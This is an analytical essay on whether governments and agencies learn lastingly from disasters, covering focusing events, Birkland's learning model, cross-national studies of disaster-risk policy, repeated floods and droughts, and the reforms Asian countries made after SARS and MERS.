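# Whether Institutions Learn Lastingly from Large Disasters They Survive

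## What counts as lasting institutional learning?

Researchers in political science and public administration who study institutional learning from disaster ask what governments and other organisations change after a shock, whether the change rests on a better understanding of what went wrong, and whether any of it lasts until the next shock. They usually study disasters large enough to force a response but small enough to leave the society able to reform, such as SARS in 2003, the attacks of 11 September 2001, the financial crisis of 2008 and COVID-19. The same questions have recently come up in discussions of artificial intelligence, where some people hope that a "warning shot", an incident that does limited harm but reveals a much larger danger, would lead to rules that argument alone has not produced.

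The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the US government's disaster relief agency, mishandled Hurricane Andrew in 1992. The next year President Clinton appointed James Lee Witt, a former state emergency manager from Arkansas, to run it. Witt shifted the agency's focus from Cold War civil defence to floods, storms and earthquakes, and his approach held up in the Midwest floods of 1993. By the end of the decade FEMA looked like an institution that had learned. But when Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, federal help came slowly. Michael Chertoff, the cabinet secretary over FEMA, eventually blamed the agency for most of the failures in the response, though the city had also failed to carry out its own emergency plan. The White House later published a "lessons learned" report. The political scientist Thomas Birkland traces FEMA's improvement and decline in *Disasters,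 Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009), and an earlier book of his has a section on Katrina and "the unlearning of lessons".

FEMA's case is probably not unusual. *Lessons We Don't Learn*, a study of emergency responders, describes the same mistakes recurring across incidents and concludes that identifying a lesson is fairly easy but learning it is much harder. The study describes its evidence for this repetition as anecdotal. Still, it points to a problem with the phrase "lessons learned", which people use for everything from a paragraph in a report to a habit that holds up under pressure fifteen years later.

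### Focusing events and policy windows

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, coined the term "focusing event" in a 1984 book on how problems get onto a government's agenda. He pictured three streams of activity, which Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises. In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something officials ought to deal with. In the policy stream, experts work up solutions. The politics stream consists of elections, lobbying and public mood. When the streams join, a policy window opens, and for a short time previously blocked reforms can pass. A disaster acts mainly on the problem stream, by drawing attention to a problem that statistics and programme evaluations had failed to make urgent.

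Legislation on oil-spill clean-up had been stuck in Congress for fourteen years when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska in 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year, and Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, credits public outrage at the highly visible damage with ending the deadlock. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results because its effects were hard to see and the politics of nuclear power were already polarised.

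Kingdon's definition of a focusing event was broad enough to include a disaster, a symbol that catches on or a politician's personal experience. Birkland narrowed it so that researchers could measure such events. He defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of harm, affects or could affect an identifiable place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at practically the same time. He calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will draw. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, call his study the gold standard among students of disaster policy, but Birkland is a co-author, so their praise deserves less weight.

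Oddly, the tighter definition excludes COVID-19, because the pandemic was not sudden, experts had expected something like it, and it was not confined to one place. DeLeo and colleagues found that it still took over the agendas of Congress and the news media, but had not produced robust lessons for similar hazards by the time they wrote. They also concede that the boundary is blurry. Swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014 built up within months, fast enough to hit governments much as an earthquake would.

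Policy windows close quickly, lasting about as long as the public and the media stay interested in the disaster and the recovery. That interest fades once people see what the solutions cost. DeLeo and colleagues cite research by Kristin O'Donovan, who found that single disasters tend not to open a window and that experience with the same problem, sometimes in neighbouring places, has to accumulate first.

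### Birkland's chain from event to learning

Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) models the steps needed for an event to lead to learning, and applies the model to aviation security, homeland security, earthquakes and hurricanes. Each step depends on the one before it, and the process can fail at any step.

The process starts with attention. News coverage jumps, legislators make speeches, and the disaster pushes other problems in its field down the list. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland 1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events changed the dominant issues in their field. In the model, though, the agenda has changed only when officials start exploring what they might do about the failure that the event exposed, and after many disasters they never get that far.

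Attention then has to mobilise people. Groups that want reform try to make the issue bigger, and groups that oppose it try to contain it. Earthquake reform often stalls at this stage. Engineers and planners care a great deal about mitigation, but hardly anyone else does. Mitigation means reducing the damage of the next disaster in advance, through building codes or limits on what people may build where. The political scientist Peter May called this area a "policy without publics". Rebuilding is the best time to introduce stricter standards, but they get the least attention then because residents and local officials want their houses and roads back.

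Where groups do mobilise, they argue about causes, and the explanation that prevails determines which remedies look sensible. After school shootings in the United States, each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem, partly to crowd out the other side's. Attention is intense, but the law usually doesn't change. Blame also shifts to people with less power. Some people blame the Katrina disaster on the "poor decisions" of poor residents who lived below sea level, which places no responsibility on the officials in charge of the levees. Claims that nobody could have foreseen the event similarly shift the blame from people to chance.

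The next stage is policy. Birkland's conditions for moving from awareness to a new law or rule are media attention, salience to a large part of the public, advocacy groups, and existing ideas that reformers can adopt. Existing ideas matter because a window of a few months leaves little time to design a regulator from scratch. Some thorough investigations still lead to no change because of cost, delay or opposition, and Birkland includes certain aviation-safety inquiries among them.

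Governments can also pass laws right after a disaster without studying it first. Birkland, in *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?* (2013), sorts official responses into five patterns. His example of this one is the USA Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the September 11 attacks without any real analysis of them. In a second pattern, investigation and reform both happen but have little to do with each other. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, was created two days before the commission that was to investigate the attacks. In a third, the inquiry states the obvious or protects officials, and in a fourth, the inquiry is careful but nobody acts on it. None of these four patterns contains completed learning.

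The remaining pattern includes every step in the chain, and his example is the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. The investigation board traced the physical cause to foam that broke off the external fuel tank. NASA then had to inspect heat shields much more closely and take steps to stop foam from damaging the wings. The reform addressed the cause the board had found, which governments often fail to do.

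### Policy change is not yet learning

A government can pass a law after a disaster without having learned anything. *Review of Lessons of Disaster* (Reiners, 2007) reports that Birkland counts a policy change as learning only when policy actors deliberately use new information revealed by the disaster to design more appropriate or effective policies. DeLeo and colleagues say that a new statute is not evidence of this. Many post-disaster laws send more money to existing agencies and programmes without anyone checking closely whether those programmes worked.

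Official reports are no better as evidence of learning. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, argues that officials often commission "lessons learned" reports to prove that somebody in authority has done something. He adapted the term "fantasy documents" from the sociologist Lee Clarke, who had applied it to disaster plans written for show. People generally ignore these reports after publication, and they can do so because it is so hard to check whether anyone learned.

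Learning also varies in depth. In the 1970s, the organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished between single-loop and double-loop learning. An organisation does single-loop learning when it corrects an action but keeps the assumption behind it, and double-loop learning when it revises the assumption. The nearest equivalent in policy research is May's distinction between instrumental learning, which is about whether policy tools work, and social learning, which is about how people define the problem and its underlying causes.

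A government that responds to a flood by building a higher levee has made a correction, and possibly a good one, but it has not questioned the assumption that people should live on the flood plain behind a wall. Davenport, Iowa, had questioned that assumption. Instead of building a floodwall, the city managed how people used the land, clearing buildings out of the flood plain and keeping it as open space. In 2001 FEMA's new director, Joseph Allbaugh, publicly scolded Davenport for this and asked how many times the taxpayer would have to pay for flooding that levees could prevent. Birkland thinks the levee failures in New Orleans four years later vindicated Davenport in some ways.

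Double-loop learning is not always better than single-loop learning. Many disasters are caused simply by a broken part or a missed inspection, and an agency that rethinks its whole mission after each one will do its ordinary work badly. An institution can also revise a correct assumption. Neither kind of learning lasts by itself, so whether an institution learned is a separate question from whether the learning lasted.

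### Four tests of durability

Four questions help to assess whether an institution has learned lastingly from a disaster. Did it adopt the reform? Did it carry the reform out? Was the reform still funded and staffed years later? Did the reform work under later stress?

In an invented example, a river floods at night and kills four hundred people, most of them asleep. Within a year parliament passes a law that gives every district a warning office with two staff, a set of river gauges and sirens. The offices open on time, the sirens work, and nobody campaigns against them. But after six dry years the finance ministry stops filling vacant posts, the engineer who knew how to recalibrate the gauges retires, and half the districts drop the monthly siren drill because residents complain about the noise. When the river rises again in the eleventh year, several gauges wrongly show normal levels and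 the sirens don't sound. The reform passes on adoption and execution but fails on upkeep and performance, even though the law has not changed.

That is decay, the gradual loss of money, staff and skill without any decision to repeal. In a rollback, somebody deliberately weakens or ends a reform, as happened to Project Impact. FEMA set up the programme in 1997 to build partnerships between local governments and businesses that would reduce disaster damage in advance. In February 2001 an earthquake struck near Olympia, Washington, and did relatively little damage in Seattle, a member city with unusually active local advocates. Supporters credited the programme. The Bush administration closed it the same year, claiming it was not effective, and members of Congress tried but failed to restore $25 million for it. Birkland notes that FEMA could end the programme rather easily because it was Witt's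 own initiative and Congress had never mandated it.

On the four tests, Project Impact did well on adoption and execution, arguably passed under stress, and still lost its funding. The evidence that it passed under stress is limited. The speech in the Congressional Record that Birkland cites for Seattle's success dates from 1 March 2001, one day after the earthquake, and he concedes elsewhere that there was little evaluation data on the programme. Neither its critics nor its supporters could prove their case, which is a weak position for any reform when a new administration is looking for cuts.

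Reforms can also be formally adopted but poorly carried out. The Stafford Act of 1988 gave American states federal money to reduce future disaster damage, on condition that they first wrote a mitigation plan. According to the research Birkland draws on, many of these plans were a formality, and the projects funded often bore little resemblance to them. From 1988 to mid-1996, this mitigation money came to less than 2 percent of federal spending on general disaster relief. Congress replaced the planning rule in 2000. Birkland concludes from the larger history that lawmakers adopted the idea of mitigation and wrote it into law, but officials' behaviour did not change because quick and generous relief wins more votes than careful prevention.

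People ultimately care about how an institution performs under stress. Because that test may not come for decades, if at all, upkeep has to serve as an imperfect proxy, since an agency can keep its budget and headcount and still be useless in a disaster.

### Why the question is hard to answer

Large disasters are rare, so careful studies of learning tend to compare only a handful. O'Donovan's 2017 study, *Policy Failure and Policy Learning*, covers three American tornadoes. With three cases, almost anything the successful ones have in common could be a coincidence. Large-sample studies ease this problem, but laws are much easier to count than lessons that people put into practice.

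There is also no untreated comparison, such as a second United States that went through the same decade without the disaster. FEMA's decline began with a change of president, before the September 11 attacks turned Washington's attention from natural hazards to terrorism. Project Impact had already ended by then, and Allbaugh had already been to Iowa. Birkland thinks the attacks made things much worse, but a researcher who compared only 2000 with 2005 would blame them for damage that had begun earlier. The same error can give a disaster credit for reforms that were already coming and happened to pass just after it.

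DeLeo and colleagues allow a decade or more for a policy's dynamics to become clear, so evaluators can judge a younger reform fairly on its adoption and execution, but only provisionally on the rest.

Each disaster also differs from the last. Katrina was a far larger test than the floods that made FEMA's reputation in the 1990s, so researchers can only infer how the agency of that period would have handled it. The Bush administration's own review argued that the storm would have overwhelmed any authority, and Birkland grants that it might well have overwhelmed even the "better" FEMA of the Clinton years. Other disaster researchers, including Kathleen Tierney and Charles Perrow, hold that the system failed faster and more thoroughly than the old one would have.

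## How often do disasters change policy?

Much of the belief that disasters bring reform is based on cases where reform followed. In *Policy Shock* (2017), Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues collected studies of oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan. They explain in the concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, that they chose events that were typically followed by regulatory change, because they wanted to know how regulators respond rather than whether they do. They quote an earlier paper by Carpenter and Sin, who called the idea that crises spur regulation a "commonplace assertion" that hardly anyone had examined empirically. They also note that American mass shootings, and perhaps Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy, brought no significant regulatory change, and that the Acid Rain Program of 1990 was adopted without a crisis.

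The book therefore shows what kinds of reform follow a crisis, but not how often reform follows. In *Recalibrating Risk*, a talk given while the book was in preparation, Wiener (2014), one of its editors, listed changes of personnel, more monitoring and disclosure, tighter standards, heavier penalties, reorganised agencies, research money, and handing part of the regulator's job to insurers or to the firms themselves. Some governments change only appearances. Wiener thought that surprise and an identifiable victim or villain matter, and that an accident may cause more scandal in a society that has grown safer. Reform can also require more than one event. Marc Allen Eisner's chapter in *Policy Shock* follows American oil-spill policy from the Santa Barbara blowout of 1969 to the *Exxon Valdez* spill twenty years later.

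### National policy in 85 countries

To measure how often disasters change policy, researchers also have to count the disasters that weren't followed by policy change. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) attempted such a count for 85 countries in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*. They were testing what they call the "disaster-reform hypothesis", the idea that frequent or severe disasters push governments to reduce the risk of the next one.

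The researchers measured policy using governments' reports under the Hyogo Framework for Action, a United Nations plan for reducing disaster risk that governments adopted in 2005. In four reporting rounds between 2007 and 2015, governments scored their own progress on 22 activities, from 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive achievement). The activities fall into five areas: making risk reduction a national priority, early warning, education and knowledge, underlying causes of risk, and preparedness. For each country, the researchers subtracted the average score for the first two rounds (2007–2011) from the average for the last two (2011–2015) and counted a positive difference as improved policy.

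The researchers took their disaster data from EM-DAT, an international database that includes an event if at least ten people died, a hundred were affected, the government declared an emergency or somebody appealed for international help. They drew 10,976 events from 1970 to 2011, but most of these served only to establish what was normal for each country. They tested the effects of the disasters of 2007–2011. They divided the number of events, the deaths, the people affected and the economic losses in those years by the country's own long-term average for each, so a value above 1 means a worse period than usual for that country. This suits the hypothesis, which is about exceptional events, because a storm season that is ordinary in one country would be a shock in another. They repeated the calculation with baselines of roughly ten, twenty, thirty and forty years.

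About three-quarters of the countries reported better scores in the second period, and a fifth reported worse ones. The gains were small, averaging between 0.15 and 0.25 points in each of the five areas. Countries that had suffered more than usual tended to report slightly less progress than countries that had suffered less than usual, but the correlation was very weak. It was clearest for economic losses. Across all the combinations the researchers tested, the estimated slope averaged −0.08, and only six slopes were statistically significant.

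Nohrstedt and colleagues then checked whether other factors were hiding an effect. They compared countries at different income levels, adjusted for each country's starting score, and looked separately at different types of hazard. The result held each time. These checks were fairly simple, though, and the researchers call their analysis exploratory and say other variables could be obscuring a relationship.

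Chile's economic losses in 2007–2011 were more than five times its long-term average, and it then reported the second-largest improvement of all 85 countries, at 0.85 points. Japan's losses, which included those from the 2011 earthquake and tsunami and the Fukushima nuclear disaster, were more than three times its average, but it reported no change. The largest improvement, 1.55 points, came from Swaziland, where disasters had affected fewer people than usual. Nohrstedt and colleagues infer that the politics after a disaster, such as how polarised the field already is and whether groups manage to mobilise, matter more than the disaster's size.

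### Weaknesses in the null result

The finding of no effect may be correct, but there are good reasons to suspect that the measurements were too crude to detect one.

Governments scored themselves, usually through officials in disaster-management agencies, and no outside body verified the scores. Nohrstedt and colleagues reply that officials had little reason to inflate their scores because reporting was voluntary and no money depended on it. They also compared the scores of Swaziland and Chile with published research on those countries. Because these two countries reported the most improvement, the comparison could detect exaggerated progress but not unreported progress.

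Changing standards could also bias the ratings against the hypothesis. Suppose officials honestly rate their flood-warning system 4, and then half the warnings fail to arrive during a flood. A few years later they may rate a much better system 3, because they now know what a good one requires. The country's score would fall even though it had learned a lot. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it would produce the kind of slight negative slope that the researchers found.

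Timing is probably a bigger problem, because the disasters and the "before" scores come from the same years, 2007 to 2011. A government that suffered an earthquake in 2008 and passed a strict building code in 2009 could already report the higher score in the first period, and the calculation would treat the reform as part of the country's starting point. If policy windows are as short as Birkland and Kingdon think, the method misses some of the reforms that disasters are most likely to produce. The data also stop in 2015, which is too early for reforms that take a decade to mature. Some countries skipped reporting rounds, including Chile and Swaziland, which each submitted only two of the four reports.

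Averaging could also hide the effect of the worst disasters. EM-DAT's threshold is low, and the study covers events ranging from earthquakes and droughts to epidemics and insect infestations. Very few countries in any five-year period suffer a disaster that dominates national politics for years. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 of the 85 countries were hit harder than usual, and that in five of them a national trauma added a full point to the policy score, which would be an enormous effect. The average for the 40 would rise by an eighth of a point. Scores outside the rich countries typically varied by around half a point from one country to the next, so a rise of an eighth of a point would be hard to tell from chance.

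The study also left out the nine countries that had usable scores but no recorded disaster in the period, so it has no disaster-free countries for comparison. It shows only that countries hit harder than usual did not improve more than countries hit less hard than usual.

Even with these objections, the data don't support the strong version of the hypothesis, in which worse disasters dependably bring more reform. If it were true, even noisy data should show some positive slope, but the results lean negative across most policy areas and baselines. A rare, large effect in a few countries remains possible.

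### Actions by cities

The same group later studied cities' actions instead of national scores, which addresses one of the objections because a list of projects is more concrete than a grade. They matched 673 disasters with 3,604 climate-adaptation actions that 549 cities in 69 countries reported in 2018 and 2019. For each city, they looked at the disasters that had struck its region in the preceding five years.

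The findings for cities broadly agree with the national ones. Disasters had a limited influence on what cities did, and the number of deaths made almost no difference. Larger cities and cities in politically stable countries reported more actions, regardless of their record of disasters.

Economic losses were an exception, but only in countries with stable politics and a civil service that recruits on merit. In those countries, greater losses went with more action against the hazard that had caused them. The researchers suspect that wealth partly explains this, because rich countries have more valuable property to lose and more capable governments. Cities were also more likely to act when the disaster was recent.

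Regions with more frequent disasters made fewer preparations for hazards they had not recently experienced. A city that floods repeatedly, for example, does not seem to become more careful about heatwaves.

Forty-seven percent of the actions dealt with a type of hazard that had recently struck the region. This overlap doesn't prove that cities learned from those disasters, since a city on a big river would prepare for floods anyway. The data also don't record when a city first adopted an action, so some of the projects may be older than the disasters.

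### The second flood or drought

The last of the four tests of durability is whether people were safer the next time, which scores and lists of projects don't measure. *The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management* (Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to applying that test to many places at once. It compares 45 pairs of events, 26 of floods and 19 of droughts, in which the same area was hit twice, on average 16 years apart. For each pair, experts rated the change from the first event to the second, from −2 (a large decrease) to +2 (a large increase), in the damage, its three drivers, and shortcomings in management, such as weak levees or poor planning. The drivers are the hazard itself, such as the depth of rain; exposure, meaning the people and property in its path; and vulnerability, meaning how easily they are harmed.

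Management shortcomings decreased in 71 percent of the pairs of events and vulnerability in 80 percent. Kreibich and colleagues take this to mean that societies tend to learn from extreme events, but some of the decrease may be part of a general trend. They also report that people's vulnerability to floods and droughts worldwide fell by a factor of about six and a half between the 1980s and the decade to 2016, and economic vulnerability by a factor of five. Many of these places would therefore probably have become less vulnerable even without the first event.

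Damage fell from the first event to the second in 20 pairs. In 18 of these, the second event was no more severe, so better management was only part of the reason. In Jakarta, a flood in 2007 killed 79 people and did €1.3 billion of direct damage. Afterwards, Indonesia set up a national disaster agency, and officials and residents got flood-risk maps and emergency training. The 2013 flood killed 38 people and cost €0.76 billion, but it was also smaller.

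A second event is a harder test when it is worse than the first. Damage rose in 11 of the 18 such pairs and fell in only two. The more convincing of these two successes was in Germany and Austria. The Danube flood of 2013 had a peak flow about 30 percent higher than the 2002 flood at the same gauge, but it caused €2.32 billion of damage, compared with €4 billion in 2002. Between the floods, the two countries had spent around €3.6 billion on flood protection, passed new legislation and building codes, and reorganised their warning and emergency services so that they worked together across borders.

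Barcelona is the other success. Storm damage there fell from €33.6 million in 1995 to €3.5 million in 2018, after the city had spent about €136 million on drainage and other structures and reorganised its early warning. But the 2018 storm dropped 45 millimetres of rain over 21 hours, whereas the 1995 storm dropped 38 millimetres in four. Drains cope much better with slow rain, so on these figures it is doubtful that the 2018 storm was the harder test.

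In seven pairs the second event was much more severe than the first, probably beyond anything local people had experienced. Kreibich and colleagues call these events unprecedented. Damage rose in six of the seven, and in the other it did not fall. They give two reasons. Levees, sewers and reservoirs protect well up to their design limit and then stop working. And after a large event, authorities usually improve their defences with that event in mind, because people overestimate the probability of what they have lived through.

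Cape Town learned something from its drought of 2003–2004. It added a dam to its water supply in 2009 and had plans for restricting demand and raising tariffs. But the next drought lasted four years instead of two and nearly emptied the city's reserves. In Malmö, Sweden, a cloudburst in 2014 overwhelmed the sewers and did about €66 million of damage, eleven times as much as the previous flood. Protection can even increase the eventual loss, because levees encourage people to settle behind them and reservoirs encourage farmers to use more water.

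These 45 pairs are not a random sample, and they might leave out places that fixed the problem so completely that no second event was bad enough to write up. The scores also depended on expert judgement, although several people reviewed each one and the pattern of correlations held when the researchers reran the analysis on random subsets. The percentages are therefore rough, but the difference between repeated and unprecedented events is more believable because the design limits of levees and reservoirs explain it.

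### Earthquakes and hurricanes in the United States

Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* helps explain why some hazards produce more learning than others. He counted stories in the *New York Times* from January 1990 to October 2002. Of the 376 about hurricanes, all but 13 concerned an actual storm. Of the 345 about earthquakes, 210 appeared when no particular earthquake was in the news. Only 4 percent of the stories about actual hurricanes dealt with mitigation, compared with 16 percent of the stories about actual earthquakes. Seismologists and engineers keep discussing earthquakes between disasters, so there is more understanding to draw on when the next one happens. Still, outside California this had led to little state planning, and few building codes took earthquakes into account.

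Congress's response to a single disaster can be narrow. It passed the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Act in 1977 in response to earthquakes in Alaska in 1964 and San Fernando in 1971. After the Midwest floods of 1993, it acted within months, raising the money for mitigation from 10 to 15 percent of federal relief and making it easier for owners to sell flood-prone property to the state. But a state still had to suffer a disaster before it got this money. Experts who had lobbied for a programme that would pay beforehand got one in 2000. Birkland considers its budget too small to do much about moderate or large disasters, although a study he cites estimated that each dollar spent on mitigation saved four.

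The attacks of 11 September 2001 exposed an obvious failure of aviation security policy. Birkland argues that governments can learn from such failures, but that learning is "by no means automatic" because the people affected have to mobilise and new ideas have to get a hearing.

### A reasonable base rate

None of this research gives the percentage of disasters that lead to reform. The closest figures are that about 74 percent of countries reported better risk-reduction policy over eight years, and that management improved in 71 percent of Kreibich and colleagues' pairs. These figures measure different things, but in both cases some improvement seems to be normal. A disaster's effect is only what it adds to that improvement, and on average the addition to national policy is too small for anyone to have detected it.

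A bad flood will therefore probably lead to modest policy changes, aimed mainly at floods of about the same size. Larger changes are more likely if the government is competent, the financial losses are large and organised groups already have a proposal ready. The changes probably won't provide much protection against a far larger flood or prompt new interest in heatwaves.

How far this applies to terrorist attacks, financial crises and pandemics is a matter of judgement, because the large samples consist mostly of floods, storms and other natural hazards. The work on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes covers cases that the editors picked because regulation had changed. Shocks on the scale of the 2008 crisis may well lead to new laws much more often than ordinary floods do, and they are so rare that an average over thousands of smaller disasters is a weak guide to them. Even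 a reliable count of new laws would not show how many were still working ten years later.

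## Did the places hit by SARS and MERS keep what they learned?

Epidemics allow a closer test of lasting learning than most floods or earthquakes do. The viruses that cause COVID-19 and SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome) are closely related, and in early 2020 COVID-19 reached the places that SARS had hit seventeen years earlier. SARS emerged in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002, and the outbreak ended the following July. The World Health Organization (WHO) counted 8,096 probable cases and 774 deaths. Mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Canada and Singapore accounted for 98 percent of the cases.

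About a fifth of SARS patients were health workers, according to WHO's *Summary of probable SARS cases with onset of illness* (2015), and in Canada and Singapore over 40 percent were. In both countries the disease spread largely through hospitals. The reforms that followed focused on hospitals, borders, case reporting and the chain of command.

### Reforms after 2003

In 1999, before SARS arrived, Taiwan replaced its old regulations with a Communicable Disease Control Act and merged several epidemic offices into one Centers for Disease Control. The act, its main law on epidemics, lets the government divide the island into disease-control regions and put every agency under a central command (Lin, Wu and Wu, 2020, *Reimagining the Administrative State in Times of Global Health Crisis*). SARS prompted additions to this framework, including a National Health Command Center, which the government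 set up the year after the outbreak to bring together information from central, regional and local authorities (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021, *Learning From Each Other in the Management of Natural Disaster and COVID-19*). Taiwan counts 668 likely SARS cases and 181 deaths, while WHO counts 346 and 37. WHO's total leaves out 325 cases that were later discarded.

*Enhancing Data Linkage to Break the Chain of COVID-19 Spread* describes how infected travellers in 2003 hid where they had been to escape quarantine. In 2020 Taiwanese officials linked the national health insurance database to immigration and customs records, which made travel histories much harder to hide. They started checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and activated the epidemic command centre on 20 January, one day before Taiwan's first confirmed case. They also reused the infrared temperature checkpoints of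 2003, added to stockpiles of protective equipment and took control of the supply of face masks. Each of six regions had designated hospitals for COVID-19 patients, with others as backup. *Effectiveness of Epidemic Preventive Policies and Hospital Strategies in Combating COVID-19 Outbreak* (Tan, Tan and colleagues, 2021) counts 766 cases and seven deaths by 20 December 2020, when Taiwan had gone 252 days without a locally transmitted case.

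Singapore's main lesson from SARS was about command. Its health ministry ran the response alone at first, then found that it needed resources from other ministries. During the outbreak, the government built a three-tier structure in which a committee of ministers decided strategy, an executive group directed resources, and an operations committee carried out the measures. It also established a standing Homefront Crisis Executive Group, which existed before 2004 and was still working in 2020 (Kim, Goh and Kang 2022, *Moving toward a common goal via cross-sector collaboration*). By then the country also had alert levels for outbreaks and a network of Public Health Preparedness Clinics that it could activate. Its COVID-19 taskforce included more than twice as many ministries as the SARS committees had.

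Hong Kong, which had lost 299 people to SARS, opened a Centre for Health Protection in 2004 and replaced its old quarantine law in 2008. *Effective COVID-19 Control* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2021) compared seven Asian places and found that Hong Kong was the quickest to respond in 2020. The paper scored 18 kinds of measure for strictness, then lowered each score the later the measure came. A measure counted in full if there were no confirmed cases yet, half if there were 50, and not at all after 100. Hong Kong scored 62.4, Taiwan 55.9, Vietnam 53.9, Singapore 50.1 and Japan 42.4.

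Mainland China scored only 4.2, partly because the formula disadvantages the country where an outbreak starts, which is likely to have passed 100 cases before it understands what it is dealing with. China had changed a great deal since 2003. When SARS broke out, it had no legal mechanism to manage a public health emergency directly, and a detected case took eight or nine days to reach official reports. The State Council issued emergency regulations in May 2003 and disease-reporting rules that November, and in 2006 a national guideline set four levels of emergency. Doctors now had to report notifiable diseases online within two hours of diagnosis. Chinese scholars had been discussing a more risk-based approach to crises since the late 1990s, according to City Perspectives, a publication of Singapore Management University, so reformers already had ideas to draw on after SARS.

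### South Korea after MERS

South Korea had three SARS cases in 2003 and no deaths. *Factors Influencing the Response to Infectious Diseases* (Lee and Jung, 2019) recounts that the government issued quarantine guidelines a month before WHO's global alert, and that WHO afterwards treated the country as a model. Twelve years later, one traveller brought in MERS (Middle East respiratory syndrome), another coronavirus disease, and South Korea had the largest outbreak outside the Middle East. An article on Devpolicy, a development-policy blog, reports 186 cases, 38 deaths and more than 16,000 people in quarantine. Laboratory results took days, only patients thought to be at risk could get a test, and 45 percent of the cases were linked to one hospital.

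South Korea's government reformed disaster management after 2003 and passed an infectious-disease law in 2010 that drew on the previous year's influenza pandemic. In 2014, after the ferry *Sewol* sank, it created a Ministry of Public Safety and Security to take charge in disasters. The early response to MERS still failed in 2015, and a later government merged the ministry into another in 2017. Lee and Jung, writing before COVID-19, saw no noticeable change in epidemic prevention and response since SARS. The success of 2003 may have been part of the problem, because the country's three SARS patients put little strain on any hospital and exposed few weaknesses.

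South Korea's reforms after MERS targeted visible failures. The country had no procedure for quickly approving commercial tests in an emergency until a revised law made one possible in 2016. That year the government raised its budget for contagious diseases and quarantine by 134 percent, from $58 million to $135 million. About half went to research and development, including test kits, according to *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development* (Lee, 2020). The Korea Centers for Disease Control and Prevention got more staff, more authority and a division in charge of laboratory testing. The government designated ten more hospitals for infectious diseases, for a total of 29, and new disclosure rules let officials publish the movements of infected people.

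South Korea confirmed its first COVID-19 case on 20 January 2020. Health officials met with about twenty biotech companies, told them what they knew about the virus and promised fast approval for test kits. More than a hundred laboratories helped check the early kits on patient samples. The government approved the first kit on 4 February and a second on 12 February, and by the 27th it had approved four manufacturers. The kits came just in time for a large outbreak in the city of Daegu, which pushed new infections above 800 in late February. The country was soon running 15,000 to 20,000 tests a day. Forty-nine days after its first case, it had done 382 times more tests per thousand people than the United States, which had reported its first case on the same day. New infections then fell steadily without a long lockdown.

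This is the most convincing example of learning from an epidemic, because each step from the failure to the result can be traced. A slow test in 2015 led to a legal change in 2016 and a fast test in 2020. But the reform was only four years old by then, and many of the officials who had lived through MERS were presumably still in their jobs, so the example is weaker evidence about whether such a system would survive seventeen quiet years.

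### Countries with and without SARS

Descriptions of places that did well can't establish that SARS was the reason. Ru, Yang and Zou (2020), in *Combating the COVID-19 pandemic*, compared places hit by SARS with the rest of the world. They first measured public attention in 178 countries and territories outside mainland China. Of these, 28 had recorded SARS cases in 2003 and ten had recorded deaths. The measure was Google's index of how often people in each place searched for "SARS" and "coronavirus" between 20 and 31 January 2020, as a share of all searches there. Only 25 of the 178 had confirmed a COVID-19 case by then, and none had more than 19, so local outbreaks prompted few of the searches.

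The average score for "SARS" was 2.6 on a scale that runs to 100. Places that had SARS cases scored about 6 points higher, and places with SARS deaths about 14 points higher. The average for "coronavirus" was 9.2, and places with SARS deaths scored about 19 points higher. These are the differences after adjusting for population, national income, trade with China, COVID-19 cases so far and continent. In most places without SARS experience, people started paying attention only in March.

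The researchers then looked at when 142 governments took six kinds of action between 1 January and 10 May 2020: closing schools, closing workplaces, cancelling public events, limiting gatherings, restricting domestic movement and controlling international travel. A country entered the analysis on the day of its first confirmed case and left it once the strictest version of the measure took effect. The model estimates how likely a government that hasn't yet acted is to act on a given day, and how that likelihood changes as cases rise. According to the working paper's coefficients, each doubling of confirmed cases raised the likelihood of closing all schools by about 50 percent in countries without SARS deaths and by about 150 percent in countries with them. For closing workplaces, the increases were about 26 percent and 150 percent. For all six measures, the likelihood rose more with each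 doubling in countries with SARS deaths.

This measures how sharply governments reacted to rising cases, and it gives stricter responses higher scores. A government that stopped its outbreak early and never needed the harshest measures therefore looks slow. Taiwan is close to that situation, since its response on Chen and colleagues' index was the second fastest of the seven places but also the second mildest.

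The evidence on deaths is the weakest. In the 2020 working paper, Ru and colleagues reported that countries with SARS deaths had on average 59.2 percent fewer cases per person, and that the share of patients who died was 24.6 percent lower. Elsewhere in the paper they say the other countries' figures were *higher* by those percentages, which would be a smaller gap. The figures are raw averages over the two months from 11 March 2020, unadjusted for age, wealth or testing, and the researchers call them suggestive. The abstract of the journal version, Ru, Yang and Zou (2021) in *Combating the COVID-19 Pandemic*, omits the claim about cases and deaths. It instead reports two new findings, that early searching went with deeper stock-market falls in countries with SARS experience and that people there complied more with social-distancing rules.

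### Was it really SARS?

Ten places with deaths is a small group, and several of them had very few. Apart from mainland China, only Hong Kong, Taiwan, Singapore and Canada had more than five SARS deaths. Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand had two each. Ru and colleagues rightly worry that their result might reflect closeness to China, so they repeat the analysis without Asia and find the same pattern. But the WHO table lists only three countries outside Asia with SARS deaths: Canada with 43, and France and South Africa with one each. It's hard to believe that a single death in 2003 changed how France prepared for epidemics.

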